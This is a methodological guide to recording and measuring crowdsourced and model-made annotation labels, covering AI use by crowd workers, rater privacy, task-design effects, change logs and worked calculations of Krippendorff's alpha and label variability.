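Mechanical Turk, launched 21 years earlier, closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its website (Amazon Mechanical Turk, 2026). *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (The Next Web, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that up to 46% of the platform's workers were using AI. That estimate came from a task in which workers summarized texts, which chatbots can easily do.

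After the closure of Mechanical Turk, customers can see their transaction history only until 28 January 2027, so dataset creators whose records lack dates or payments should copy those details from it before then. Nobody can repeat a Mechanical Turk task on its original platform, so a rerun of HateXplain in Lagos would change the platform as well as the region. One remedy is to run two new rounds on a surviving platform, one in Nigeria and one in the United States, and compare them.

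*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers. Prolific was already the more common choice, used by 53 of them, compared with 47 for Mechanical Turk.

Most of the recent measurements of AI use on Prolific are low. In June 2026, *Hybrid Panels* (2026) surveyed 1,201 German participants on Prolific. 6% reported using AI to write answers or choose between options, 73% reported no use, and the rest reported using it for small improvements to their language. But people may not admit to cheating. Everyone Xu and Malkin flagged on Prolific had denied using AI.

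*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. These records are better evidence than workers' own admissions of AI use. AI help was rare and highly concentrated, but researchers routinely approved the work that involved it. Workers who submit AI answers can therefore keep a high approval rate, which makes that rate a weak defence against such answers. The method misses help from other chatbots, and workers with something to hide may be less willing to donate their histories.

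Software agents, which can complete a whole task without a person, are a separate risk. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, writes in an open letter that his company tested 5,200 participants on ten platforms and found agents in at most 1% of cases on every platform except Mechanical Turk. Prolific has a commercial interest in that result. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes a test by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific's respondents passed a video-based check, against 17% of 240 attempts by AI agents. Agents improve quickly, so the record should include the date and exact form of any check for agents.

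Nearly all this evidence concerns surveys and written answers. A rater who only has to click "hateful", "offensive" or "normal" saves little effort by consulting a chatbot, and may be less tempted to use one. But an AI agent can click as easily as it can write, and tasks that ask for an explanation or a free description closely resemble the surveys.

AI-generated answers can also make a dataset look better than it is. Xu and Malkin measured how similar replies were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. Suspected AI replies had an average similarity of 0.535 to one another, compared with 0.347 among the other replies. If several raters give the same post to the same chatbot, their labels will probably match, raising the dataset's agreement score even though no person judged the post.

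For any round since late 2022, creators should record whether raters were allowed to use AI, how the creators checked for it, how many submissions they flagged and what they did with them. Among the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI answers, 57% had excluded some, 27% had kept some with a warning label and 14% had kept some without special treatment. Because detection is uncertain, labelling each suspect answer is the most useful option for later users, who can then run their analysis with and without those answers.

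### Protecting the raters

All these entries describe people, and together they can identify someone without a name. If HateXplain had listed the sex, one of five age groups and one of ten countries for each of its 253 workers, there would have been 100 possible combinations, with an average of two or three workers in each. Some workers would have been the only one with their combination. A colleague or relative who recognized one could read that person's opinion of every post they had labelled. Times of day also show when the person works.

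Replacing account numbers with random codes is a necessary first step. Users can still see which labels came from the same rater, which they need to study disagreement. But a rare combination of age, place and language could identify a rater even without the account number. Creators have three further options, each with a drawback.

| Option | What the public sees | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
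| Ranges | "Aged 35 to 44, West Africa, first week of March" | They can't separate Nigerians from Ghanaians, or labels made before a news event from those made after it |
| Grouped counts | "140 raters in Nigeria, 85 in Ghana" | They can't test whether the two groups labelled the same posts differently |
| Restricted access | A summary, with full data for approved researchers | They have to wait for permission, and may never get it if the people in charge move on |

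Creators can make grouped counts more useful by publishing them for each item, such as three "hateful" labels from Nigeria and one from Ghana. But the Ghanaian count then reveals one person's answer. The usual solution is to hide any group below a minimum size, but then users often can't check whether a minority reads the posts differently.

Christoforou and colleagues needed restricted data for their comparison because the public files of 2018 tags did not show how often one worker had repeated a tag for the same photograph. The team behind the 2018 round gave them the raw data. Pınar Barlas had worked on both studies, which may have helped. Creators who restrict access to their data should name an institution that will handle requests after they have left.

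Network addresses need the strictest treatment because they can be traced to a household. Xu and Malkin told participants in the consent form that they would record these addresses, along with typing, clicks and mouse movements. Dataset creators can use the addresses to check which countries annotators were in and look for shared internet connections, publish the totals and then delete the addresses. Nobody can repeat the checks with a better method after the deletion, so the record should include the method and date of the checks.

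For most public datasets, a reasonable compromise is to publish the platform, entry conditions, pay and dates of each round in full, since these describe the task and seldom expose anyone. Raters' countries can be given exactly where there are many raters from each, and ages can be given as ranges. The exact time of each label and the rarer personal details can go into the restricted files. Raters should know which details will be public and which restricted before they start, because consent to take part in a study does not automatically cover publishing a profile of the rater.

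## Recording the annotation task and every change to it

The record should contain the task exactly as raters saw it, because published descriptions often leave out much of it. A paper may report that workers marked tweets for hate speech and offensive language without saying whether both questions appeared on the same screen, which came first or how many tweets each worker had already read. Researchers have found that changing such details can change the labels, even when the items stay the same.

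### Five layouts for the same tweets

In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues had 917 Prolific workers in the United States label 3,000 English tweets. Each worker labelled up to 50 tweets as containing hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. All workers read the same tutorial, but the researchers randomly assigned each one to one of five layouts of the labelling screen. Three workers labelled each tweet in each layout.

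| Layout | Labels marking offensive language | Labels marking hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen per tweet with all the options | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all the tweets, then offensive language for all of them | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all the tweets, then hate speech for all of them | 59.0% | 31.8% |

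The one-screen layout produced the fewest labels of each kind. Workers may have ticked the first option that fitted and moved on, or seeing both options may have led them to distinguish more sharply between the two. In the last two layouts, workers may have been tired by the time they saw the tweets again. Kern and colleagues could not separate these explanations and regret not adding a sixth layout with the options in reverse order.

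Kern and colleagues also summarize an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which putting the two questions on separate screens lowered the share of tweets marked offensive. Workers marked 40.0% of tweets as offensive when both questions shared a screen, and 35.4% or 33.8% when the questions were separate, depending on which came first. Separating the questions raised the share in the later experiment, so nobody can correct an old dataset for its layout by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

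Kern and colleagues also compared the layouts tweet by tweet, using the most common of the three labels each tweet received in each layout. Krippendorff's alpha between pairs of layouts ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Layout does not explain all of this disagreement, because two groups of three workers would have differed on some tweets even with identical screens. The study ran each layout only once, so it did not measure how much they would have differed. The tweets were also unusually hard to label, since raters in an older project had split on almost two-thirds of them.

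Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, a language model often adapted for classifying text, on the labels from each layout. They tested the models on 750 other tweets, using labels from all five layouts combined. On offensive language, models trained on one-screen labels had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) of 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the rest. That gap is small, but the one-screen models' predictions agreed with those of the other models at an alpha of only 0.68 to 0.75, while predictions from the other four layouts' models agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. Models did not score better when tested on labels from their own layout, so a team can't rely on a drop in the score to reveal a mismatch between the training and test layouts.

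*Activating the Annotator* (2026) added a step to the task for some raters, meant to draw out their own experience. The 60 raters who had this step gave a higher average harm rating than the 44 who did not (3.12 versus 2.78), and their labels for each item were more widely spread. Some of the extra spread may be due to the number of raters, because each item had about 20 raters with the step and 15 without it, and more raters tend to produce a greater variety of answers.

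### How earlier items affect later labels

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, compare labelling with answering a survey, where earlier questions can influence later answers. They report that Beck and others (2024) found that the later a tweet appeared, the less likely workers were to label it hateful or offensive. The experiment could not establish the cause. Workers may have become bored, or a very hateful tweet may have made the following ones look mild.

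In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn had already found such dependence in three crowdsourced datasets. A poor item could raise or lower the score of the next one. A rater quoted in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that they tended to give texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row.

Giving each rater a different random order prevents one sequence from affecting everybody's labels, but order can still affect each rater's labels. Random order also can't be used with active learning, in which a program picks the next item whose label is likely to improve the model most. Whatever the method, the creators should store each item's position with its label, so users can check whether the labels drift during a session.

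### What to store

The record has to include the instructions and show whether each definition was on the labelling screen or behind a link. Eckman and colleagues note from survey research that people often don't read instructions or open links to definitions. The record also has to include any examples workers were shown. One specialist told Ramírez and colleagues that if the instructions for a writing task include a useful example, most workers will imitate it.

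| Entry | What the creators should store |
|---|---|
| Instructions and examples | The full text in every language, including the tutorial |
| Label options | Exact wording and order; whether raters could choose several; any "don't know" option |
| Interface | Source files and a screenshot of every screen |
| Item order | The method of ordering, and each item's position for each rater |
| Time limit | The minutes allowed, and what happened to unfinished work |
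| Training | Practice items, their correct answers and the pass mark |
| Control questions | The items with known answers, how often they appeared and the score below which a rater was out |
| Labels per item | The number planned and the number obtained |
| Rejection rule | What made a submission invalid, and who decided |
| Stopping rule | What ended the labelling: a date, a budget or a level of quality |
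| Final-label rule | How the creators combined the raw labels, including ties |

Anyone else who wants to run the same task needs its source files, since a screenshot only shows what raters saw. Control questions should stay private while labelling continues, because raters who find the answers could pass these checks without doing the work.

An option to express uncertainty can be informative even if raters rarely use it. Eckman and colleagues describe one experiment in which fewer than 3% of raters chose "don't know", and offering it did not change the overall distribution of labels. In another, raters marked themselves uncertain more often in certain genres of text, and the trained model also performed poorly on those genres. If a dataset has no uncertain labels, users need to know whether raters had the option to give them.

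The checklist by Ramírez and colleagues is a good template for most of these entries. Its 37 items fall into six groups: experimental design, the crowd, the task, quality control, the outcome and the requester (whoever sets the task). The 12 items on the task and quality control cover nearly everything in the table. Another item covers the link to the resulting data and whether the data contains individual or combined labels. The creators fill in one checklist per experiment and repeat the task items for each task.

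The checklist is for experiments, so a routine labelling project has to adapt it. Questions about assigning workers to experimental conditions apply only when the project compares two versions of its task. One of the specialists suggested including the stopping rule, but Ramírez and colleagues left it out because they decided it concerned data collection more than experiments. The checklist also has no place for successive versions of the instructions, and it dates from 2021, before labelling by chatbot became common.

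Its item on pilots records only whether any were run. Oppenlaender, Abbas and Gadiraju (2023), in *The State of Pilot Study Reporting in Crowdsourcing*, point out that this gives readers little information, since researchers use pilots to settle the pay and the design of the task. A dataset's creators should keep each pilot version of the task and record why they abandoned it. Otherwise, someone who later revises the instructions may return to wording that has already failed.

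### Raw labels

Suppose a project has three people label each of 12,000 forum posts as a threat, an insult or acceptable. Its raw file contains one row for every label:

| Post | Rater | Round | Task version | Position | Time | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,214 | R017 | 1 | 1.2 | 12th | 25 March, 10:14 | Threat |
| 6,214 | R052 | 1 | 1.2 | 3rd | 25 March, 11:40 | Insult |
| 6,214 | R088 | 1 | 1.2 | 19th | 26 March, 09:05 | Acceptable |

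The final labels belong in a separate file, together with the rule that produced them.

The rule matters because these three rows could lead to different final labels. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) describes the rules in use. Some projects take the most common label and discard ties, which would remove post 6,214 from the dataset. Others take the most common label but ask another rater to break ties. Stricter projects require more than half the raters, or all of them, to agree. Statistical methods give more weight to raters estimated to be more expert.

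A user who has only majority labels can't tell a unanimous vote from a two-to-one vote. If a model later misses many insults, the user can't check whether the raters disagreed about those posts, whether one careless rater labelled most of them, or whether the trouble began with a new version of the task. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022) warns that combining labels hides the causes of poor model performance. With raw labels, the user can also remove a suspect rater's labels and recalculate the result.

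Majority labels can also misrepresent many raters. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) examined eight tasks from three datasets. In many of the tasks, a significant proportion of raters had agreement scores between 0 and 0.4 with the majority label. Some of these raters may have been careless, but carelessness alone would not explain well why the scores could also differ significantly between social groups.

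Rejected submissions should stay in the raw file, marked as rejected, with the reason given. Removing raters or labels that diverge from the rest raises the agreement a project reports, and users can detect this only if they can see what the project removed. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that high agreement scores depend on such removals, which is too sweeping, since raters also agree when the items are easy.

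### The change log

Long projects rarely finish with the task they started with. The project with 12,000 posts began on 2 March 2026 with two labels, "abusive" and "acceptable", and made four changes:

| Date | Change | Reason | Items affected | Can users pool old and new labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Clarified the wording: "attacks a person" became "attacks a person or a group" | Raters asked whether insults to a nationality counted | Posts 1 to 3,000, of which 410 mention a group | Yes, after raters relabel the 410, if a test finds no change in the others |
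| 23 March | Split "abusive" into "threat" and "insult" | Moderators handle threats separately | Posts 1 to 6,000, which have only the old labels | Only as abusive or acceptable, and only if a test shows that the split did not alter that choice |
| 6 April | Replaced the raters: a vendor's staff in Kenya took over from Prolific workers in South Africa | Too few workers were available | Posts 9,001 to 12,000 | Not until both groups have labelled a shared sample with similar results |
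| 20 April | Changed the final-label rule: count threats and insults together before comparing them with "acceptable" | 212 posts had tied votes | Final labels of those 212 posts; no raw labels | Yes, once the creators have recalculated every final label |

Merging threats and insults back into "abusive" may not undo the second change. It assumes that raters draw the line around "acceptable" in the same place with three options as with two, and the experiments with tweets give reason to doubt that.

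The split also caused the ties that led to the fourth change. Under the old labels, two raters who objected to a post outvoted one who did not. After the split, the same two could choose different kinds of abuse and create a tie, as they did for post 6,214, which the project then discarded. The creators can restore all 212 posts lost this way as "abusive, type undecided" without asking anyone to relabel them, but only because they kept the raw labels.

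Replacing the raters calls for a new round number as well as a log entry. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of papers on language processing, counts labelling as separate experiments if the aim, rater pool, recruitment, pay or kind of item differs, or if a round has its own guidelines, raters or agreement figures. By that rule, the Kenyan staff's labels and the South African workers' labels should have separate agreement scores.

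### Testing whether a change matters

The creators can test whether old and new labels can be pooled by having raters label a shared sample under both versions of the task. They also need a second group of raters to label the sample under the old version, to show how much the labels vary when the task stays the same. *Consistency is Key* (2023) had people repeat their labelling in four language tasks and found that they sometimes contradicted even their own earlier answers.

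All three groups should work at the same time, and the project should assign each rater to a group at random. In *Challenges and strategies for running controlled crowdsourcing experiments*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2020) instead published versions of a task as separate jobs, one after another, and 38% of the workers they observed returned for another job. Returning workers were faster. Even among new workers, the time per decision fell from 24 seconds in one run to 14 seconds in a second run of the same version. Anyone who had changed the task between those runs could easily have attributed the speedup to the change.

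If the change is to the raters, the groups of raters come from the two pools instead, and everyone uses the same version of the task. For a change in wording, half the sample should be items that the new wording might affect, and half should be chosen at random. A clarification about groups could change the labels of posts that mention a group without affecting the rest, and a purely random sample would contain few such posts.

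The analysis has to consider the direction of the changes as well as their number. Suppose the sample has 400 posts, and the two groups with the old version disagree on the final label for 60 of them. The first of those groups and the group with the new version disagree on 64, which is almost the same number. Between the old-version groups, 31 posts go from acceptable to abusive and 29 go the other way. With the new version, 52 go from acceptable to abusive and only 12 go the other way. The new wording has raised the share of posts labelled abusive by ten percentage points, so pooling the labels would make abuse appear to increase on the day the wording changed.

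With three raters per post in each group, this test takes 3,600 labels, a tenth of the project's total. At £0.90 for 20 posts, the labels cost £162 plus the platform's fees. A sample of 400 can miss a shift of two or three points, so the log should include the sample size and margin of error, not just "no difference found".

### Labels made by language models

When the rater is a language model, the prompt takes the place of the instructions and the interface. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave seven models the 3,000 tweets from the layout experiment. They kept the definitions the same but varied whether the model answered the two questions together or separately, whether it received one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. Every model ran each of the 12 resulting versions of the task three times.

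A model gave nearly the same labels when rerun with the same prompt version, with a median kappa of 0.91 (kappa, like alpha, measures agreement corrected for chance). Between different versions, the median fell to 0.76. Repeating a run is therefore a poor test of whether the labels depend on the prompt's design.

| Change to the task | Average effect on offensive labels | Average effect on hate speech labels |
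|---|---|---|
| Both questions together, offensive language first | +2.7 points | +2.3 points |
| Both questions together, hate speech first | +1.1 points | −0.7 points |
| Model states its confidence | +2.3 points | −1.0 points |
| Six tweets at a time | −5.9 points | +1.8 points |

Presenting six tweets at a time raised the share of hate speech labels for three models and lowered it for four. The choice of model had an even larger effect. On average, GPT-5.4 marked 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech, while GPT-4o-mini marked 39.8%. For the estimated share of offensive language, sampling error alone gives a margin of plus or minus 1.5 percentage points. Adding the variation from repeated runs, task versions and models widens the margin to 12.8 points.

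Putting both questions on one screen had lowered the share of offensive labels among human raters by about six points, but asking them together raised it among the models. A pilot with human raters can expose a confusing definition, but it can't replace a test of the model that will do the labelling. Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two reasonable versions of the task with the same model and items. They did not test different wordings or models from the Claude and Gemini families. Labelling hate speech may also be more sensitive to task design than a factual task.

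*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends recording how each set of model-made labels was produced. The record should include the model and its version, the prompt, the structure and presentation of the task, any request for confidence, the date, and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. The guide also recommends logging every revision of the prompt, because the final version doesn't show what the team tried before. Its sample program saves the full prompt, settings, label and stated reasoning for each item. However, the program puts the time only in the log's file name, and a job that runs for days needs a time on every request.

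The date matters because companies can alter a hosted model without announcing it. A version number helps, but the company may have withdrawn that version before somebody tries to repeat the work. Fang and colleagues therefore suggest running an openly available model on one's own computers if exact repetition is important, although large models need expensive hardware.

Researchers choose the temperature for different reasons. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) started GPT-4 at 0.7 because that was the default, and avoided zero because repeated runs would then be trivially consistent. Yet *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing* (2025), which aimed for five runs on each of 34 news articles, found small differences between runs even at zero. The temperature may matter less than the design of the task. *Text Analytics Evaluation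 Framework* (2026) tested three models at four temperatures from 0.01 to 1 and found that their performance hardly changed. But as with human raters, similar scores do not guarantee the same labels, so the temperature belongs in the record.

Some teams run a model several times and take a majority vote. *Function-based Labels for Complementary Recommendation* (2025) cites earlier evidence that voting over at least seven outputs, at a temperature of 0.6 or more, improves accuracy. The raw file should record seven such outputs as seven runs of one rater. If it lists seven raters, users will mistake the model's consistency with itself for agreement between independent judges.

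### What the human reviewer saw

For many labels, a model now suggests the label and a person confirms or corrects it. This is faster than labeling from scratch, but Eckman and colleagues warn that reviewers may trust the suggestion too much and leave errors uncorrected. The record should state whether reviewers saw the model's label, confidence or reasoning before forming their own judgment, and whether accepting the suggestion took less effort than changing it. It should also include both the suggestion and the reviewer's label, so that users can count the corrections.

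A low number of corrections could mean that the model was good or that the reviewers passively accepted its suggestions. To tell which, some annotators have to label without suggestions. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023) describes a careful design for making this comparison in sentence analysis. Pairs of annotators worked from scratch on some texts and from machine-made analyses on others, and nobody handled the same text twice. The researchers also prepared a separate set of correct answers to compare the results against.

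*What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a study of services that resell access to language models, used a simpler check and recorded it well. One author labelled answers entirely by hand while another reviewed a model's suggested labels. In the first batch, they agreed on 245 of the 252 items that both had labelled, so the suggestions probably had not misled the reviewer much. The paper also separates the submitted labels from the final ones and reports that the team applied a clarified rule to two labels. Of 480 labels from an earlier stage, 174 belonged to answers identical to ones the authors had reviewed, and the other 306 were still the model's own. The paper states that the review does not validate those 306. Describing all 480 as "checked by humans" would have been wrong for nearly two-thirds of them.

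## Measuring the labels from one round

The scorecard's entries for agreement, variability and number of raters need only the raw labels from a single round. A tiny invented round is enough to show the arithmetic. Four raters say whether each of five posts is abusive:

| Post | Yes | No | Pairs of raters who disagree (of 6) | Index of qualitative variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
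| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

### Agreement

Inel and colleagues measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha because it works with any number of raters, with several types of label and with gaps in the data. Its formula is:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how often two raters of the same post give different labels. Four raters make six pairs per post, so five posts have 30 pairs. Ten of those pairs disagree, so the observed disagreement is 10 ÷ 30 = 0.333.

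Expected disagreement is the probability that two labels differ when picked at random from the whole round, regardless of which post they belong to. The round has 20 labels, ten yes and ten no. They make 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2), of which 100 (10 × 10) combine a yes with a no, so expected disagreement is 100 ÷ 190, or about 0.526.

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.333 ÷ 0.526, or about 0.37. The raters agreed in two-thirds of the pairs, but random labels would have agreed in nearly half.

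*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a shortcut for yes/no labels that confirms the result. The first step is to divide each post's number of disagreeing pairs by the number of raters minus one and add the results, which gives (0 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 0) ÷ 3 = 3.333. The second is to multiply this sum by the number of labels minus one, divide by the product of the yes and no counts, and subtract from 1, which gives 1 − (19 × 3.333) ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.367. A common mistake is to take expected disagreement as exactly 0.5 because half the labels are yes. This counts pairs of a label with itself and lowers alpha to 0.33. With thousands of labels, the difference is negligible.

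An item with only one label has no second label to compare it with, so Krippendorff's alpha excludes it. In one of Krippendorff's examples, this leaves 40 of the 41 labels. If many items in a dataset had a single rater, alpha may describe only a small part of the data, so the scorecard should give the number of items that contributed.

For numerical labels, alpha weights each disagreement by the square of the difference, so 2 against 9 counts far more than 2 against 3. In the example with 41 labels from 1 to 5, alpha is 0.74 when the labels are treated as unordered categories, 0.82 as ranks and 0.85 as numbers.

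The gap between versions of alpha can be much wider. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, had five people read newspaper articles about an election and rate how each portrayed the challenger, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 when the ratings were treated as ranks but 0.48 when they were treated as unordered categories, because most disagreements were only one point apart. A scorecard that gives "alpha 0.76" without naming the version is therefore hard to compare with any other.

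### The spread of labels on each item

Alpha describes the whole round, so it can't show which posts divided the raters. For labels that are categories, Inel and colleagues use the index of qualitative variation (IQV). If K is the number of label options, then:

IQV = K ÷ (K − 1) × (1 − the sum of the squared shares)

On post 2, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and their squares add up to 0.625. Subtracting that from 1 gives 0.375, and multiplying by K ÷ (K − 1), which is 2, gives an IQV of 0.75. Post 3 is evenly split and scores 1, the maximum. Posts 1 and 5 are unanimous and score 0.

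Inel and colleagues call variability low up to 0.33, high from 0.66 and medium in between. These cut-offs suit tasks with many raters. With four raters and two options, the score can only be 0, 0.75 or 1, so no post can have medium variability. HateXplain has three raters per post and three labels, and a two-to-one vote scores 0.67, so every post without a unanimous vote would count as highly variable. In a yes/no task, an item with a single dissenter has low variability only if it has at least 12 raters.

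IQV also depends on the number of options. An even split between two labels scores 1 if those are the only options but 0.56 if there are nine, even if nobody used the other seven. Hayes and Krippendorff reject measures of agreement that depend on how many options the designers offered, and the same objection applies to IQV. It is useful for finding the most disputed items within one task, but comparing it across tasks with different numbers of options or raters is risky.

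A score of 0 is also weaker evidence that a post is clear than it looks, because raters sometimes agree by chance. If a post divides the whole rater pool exactly in half, three raters chosen at random will still be unanimous a quarter of the time, and four raters an eighth of the time.

For numerical labels, the scorecard uses the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical label is from the average. Suppose four raters score the similarity of two words from 0 to 10. Scores of 5, 6, 6 and 7 have an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.7. Scores of 2, 4, 8 and 10 for another pair of words have the same average but a standard deviation of 3.2. If the dataset contained only averages, the two pairs would look identical.

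The standard deviation can't distinguish general uncertainty from a split between two opposed groups. Scores of 2, 5, 7 and 10 and scores of 3, 3, 9 and 9 both have a standard deviation of about 3. The standard deviation also tends to be small near the ends of the scale, where raters have less room to differ. Both are reasons to publish the individual scores as well.

Inel and colleagues use the standard deviation for yes/no labels too, with yes as 1 and no as 0. The five posts then score 0, 0.43, 0.5, 0.43 and 0. For such labels, IQV is four times the square of the standard deviation, so both measures put the posts in the same order. Some programs divide by the number of raters minus one instead of the number of raters, which gives slightly larger values, so the scorecard should state which divisor was used. The paper gives no cut-offs for standard deviations.

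### How many raters the task needs

Inel and colleagues estimate this number by drawing smaller groups from the raters they already have:

1. For each item, pick three of its raters at random, then calculate alpha for the whole dataset from their labels.
2. Do this 100 times and find the standard deviation of the 100 alphas.
3. Use a chi-squared test to check whether that spread exceeds 0.01.
4. If it does, try four raters per item, then five, and so on. The answer is the first number that passes.

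The test divides the standard deviation of a group size's 100 alphas by 0.01, squares the result and multiplies it by 99. If the true standard deviation were 0.01, this value would exceed 123.2 only 5% of the time, so a group size passes if its measured standard deviation is at most about 0.011.

The paper's rule for choosing the number of raters contradicts itself. The rule is to take the smallest group at which the test fails to reject the assumption that the spread is within the limit, "i.e., p < .05", but a p-value below 0.05 means that the test does reject it. A program that followed the printed rule would usually stop at three raters, where the spread tends to be widest. Since the reported answers range from 6 to about 95, the analysis probably used the correct rule, p ≥ 0.05.

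A more serious problem is that the paper doesn't specify whether the same rater can be drawn twice for one item. If not, the spread must fall to zero as the group approaches the full set of raters. For the five posts, drawing three of the four raters per post gives alphas that can range from 0.25 to 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.15. With all four, only one selection is possible, so all 100 alphas are 0.37 and the spread is zero. The procedure would lead to the conclusion that the task needs four raters only because each post had four.

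The paper calls the procedure a "bootstrap", which usually means that the same rater can be drawn twice. If so, the spread no longer has to fall to zero. But a rater drawn twice agrees perfectly with themselves, which inflates alpha. With 15 raters per item and a true alpha of 0.40, the average result would be about 0.44.

The published answers also appear to depend on the number of items:

| Task | Items | Raters needed |
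|---|---|---|
| Concepts of any kind shown in news videos | 969 | 6 |
| People in the videos | 234 | 11 |
| Locations in the videos | 223 | 11 |
| Events in the videos | 208 | 12 |
| Organizations in the videos | 59 | 14 |
| Product reviews | 20 | About 90 |
| Crisis tweets | 20 | 85 to 95 |

All the video tasks had 15 raters per item. Among them, the spread in alpha never falls as the number of items shrinks. This would be expected even if every task were equally difficult, because alpha combines all the items, and less of the random variation cancels out when there are fewer of them. Other things being equal, the spread with 59 items would be about four times as wide as with 969.

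Inel and colleagues take the 14 as a sign that organizations are harder to judge and may need even more raters. Agreement on organizations was low, but the small number of items and the limit of 15 raters could also have produced that number. Inel and colleagues also describe their method as "agnostic to the dataset size", which can't be right for this entry. The number of items doesn't explain everything, though, because a word-similarity task with 353 items needed about 12 raters in its first round, more than expected from the table. Each item in that round had either 13 or 16 raters, so the result was again close to the number available.

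A simple check is to rerun the analysis without a third of the raters. If the result falls by about a third, it reflects the number of raters more than what the task requires.

The procedure also keeps the items fixed, although a different sample of items could change alpha just as much. Leaving out post 3 raises alpha from 0.37 to 0.53, and leaving out post 1 lowers it to 0.17. Hayes and Krippendorff estimate a margin of error instead. Their 40 articles had 239 pairs of ratings. A program drew 239 pairs at random, allowing repeats, and calculated alpha. It did this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results ran from 0.71 to 0.81. Drawing pairs separately can make this range too narrow because ratings of the same article are related, so it is safer to draw whole articles with all their ratings.

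Even a precise alpha doesn't show how many raters a dataset should have per item. According to Hayes and Krippendorff, alpha does not depend on the number of raters. Adding raters from the same pool therefore makes the estimate steadier but does not raise it. The combined label does improve, because individual raters' errors tend to cancel out. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a review of agreement measures for language data, describes a separate measure for combined labels called k-rater reliability.

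The Spearman–Brown formula, long used in psychological testing, roughly estimates the reliability of the average label from *k* raters as *ka* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*a*), where *a* is alpha. With an alpha of 0.37, four raters give a reliability of about 0.70, and reaching 0.80 takes seven. The formula assumes that the extra raters resemble the first ones and make independent mistakes. Users usually train models on the combined labels, so for most creators this estimate is more useful than the number of raters at which alpha stops changing.

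### What low agreement can mean

When alpha is low, the raw labels offer some clues to the cause:

| Possible cause | What the raw labels may show |
|---|---|
| Poor instructions | Raters confuse the same two labels, or disagree on one type of item |
| Unsuitable raters | One or two raters disagree with everyone else and fail control questions |
| Ambiguous items | Variation is high on some items and close to zero on the rest |
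| Real differences of opinion | Raters with similar backgrounds agree with one another but not with other groups |

These patterns overlap. Raters may disagree about insults to politicians because the instructions don't mention them, because the posts lack context, because people differ on how much politicians should put up with, or for several of these reasons at once.

The totals for each item are not enough to tell them apart. Here are two versions of who said yes to the five posts:

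| Rater | Posts marked yes, version 1 | Posts marked yes, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| C | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| D | 1 | 1, 2 |

Both versions have the totals 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so they have the same alpha and IQVs. In version 1, the raters rank the posts identically but set different thresholds. The instructions may not explain how bad a post has to be to count, or the raters may differ in what they tolerate. In version 2, rater A disagrees with the others. Removing A raises alpha to 0.75, whereas removing any one rater from version 1 raises it to 0.48 at most.

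That does not prove rater A was careless. Five posts are far too few to judge anyone, and A might be the only one who recognized a slur in post 4. *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), a paper on a free program for calculating alpha, describes a way to measure how much each rater or item affects the result. It's a good way to decide which labels to read first, but not which ones to delete.

High agreement is also worth checking. James points out that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce it. Tight deadlines can too, because hurried raters fall back on superficial judgments. If every rater marks a post as abusive as soon as they see a swear word, alpha will be very high, even though some of those posts may not be abusive.

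### Rare labels

Alpha can be low even when raters agree on nearly every item. Suppose two raters label 1,000 posts and disagree on 40 of them:

| | Hateful posts are common | Hateful posts are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both say hateful | 480 | 10 |
| They disagree | 40 | 40 |
| Both say acceptable | 480 | 950 |
| Simple agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Expected disagreement | 0.500 | 0.058 |
| Alpha | 0.92 | 0.31 |

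When hateful posts are rare, two labels picked at random will almost always both be "acceptable". Expected disagreement is therefore very low, so 40 disagreements is high by comparison.

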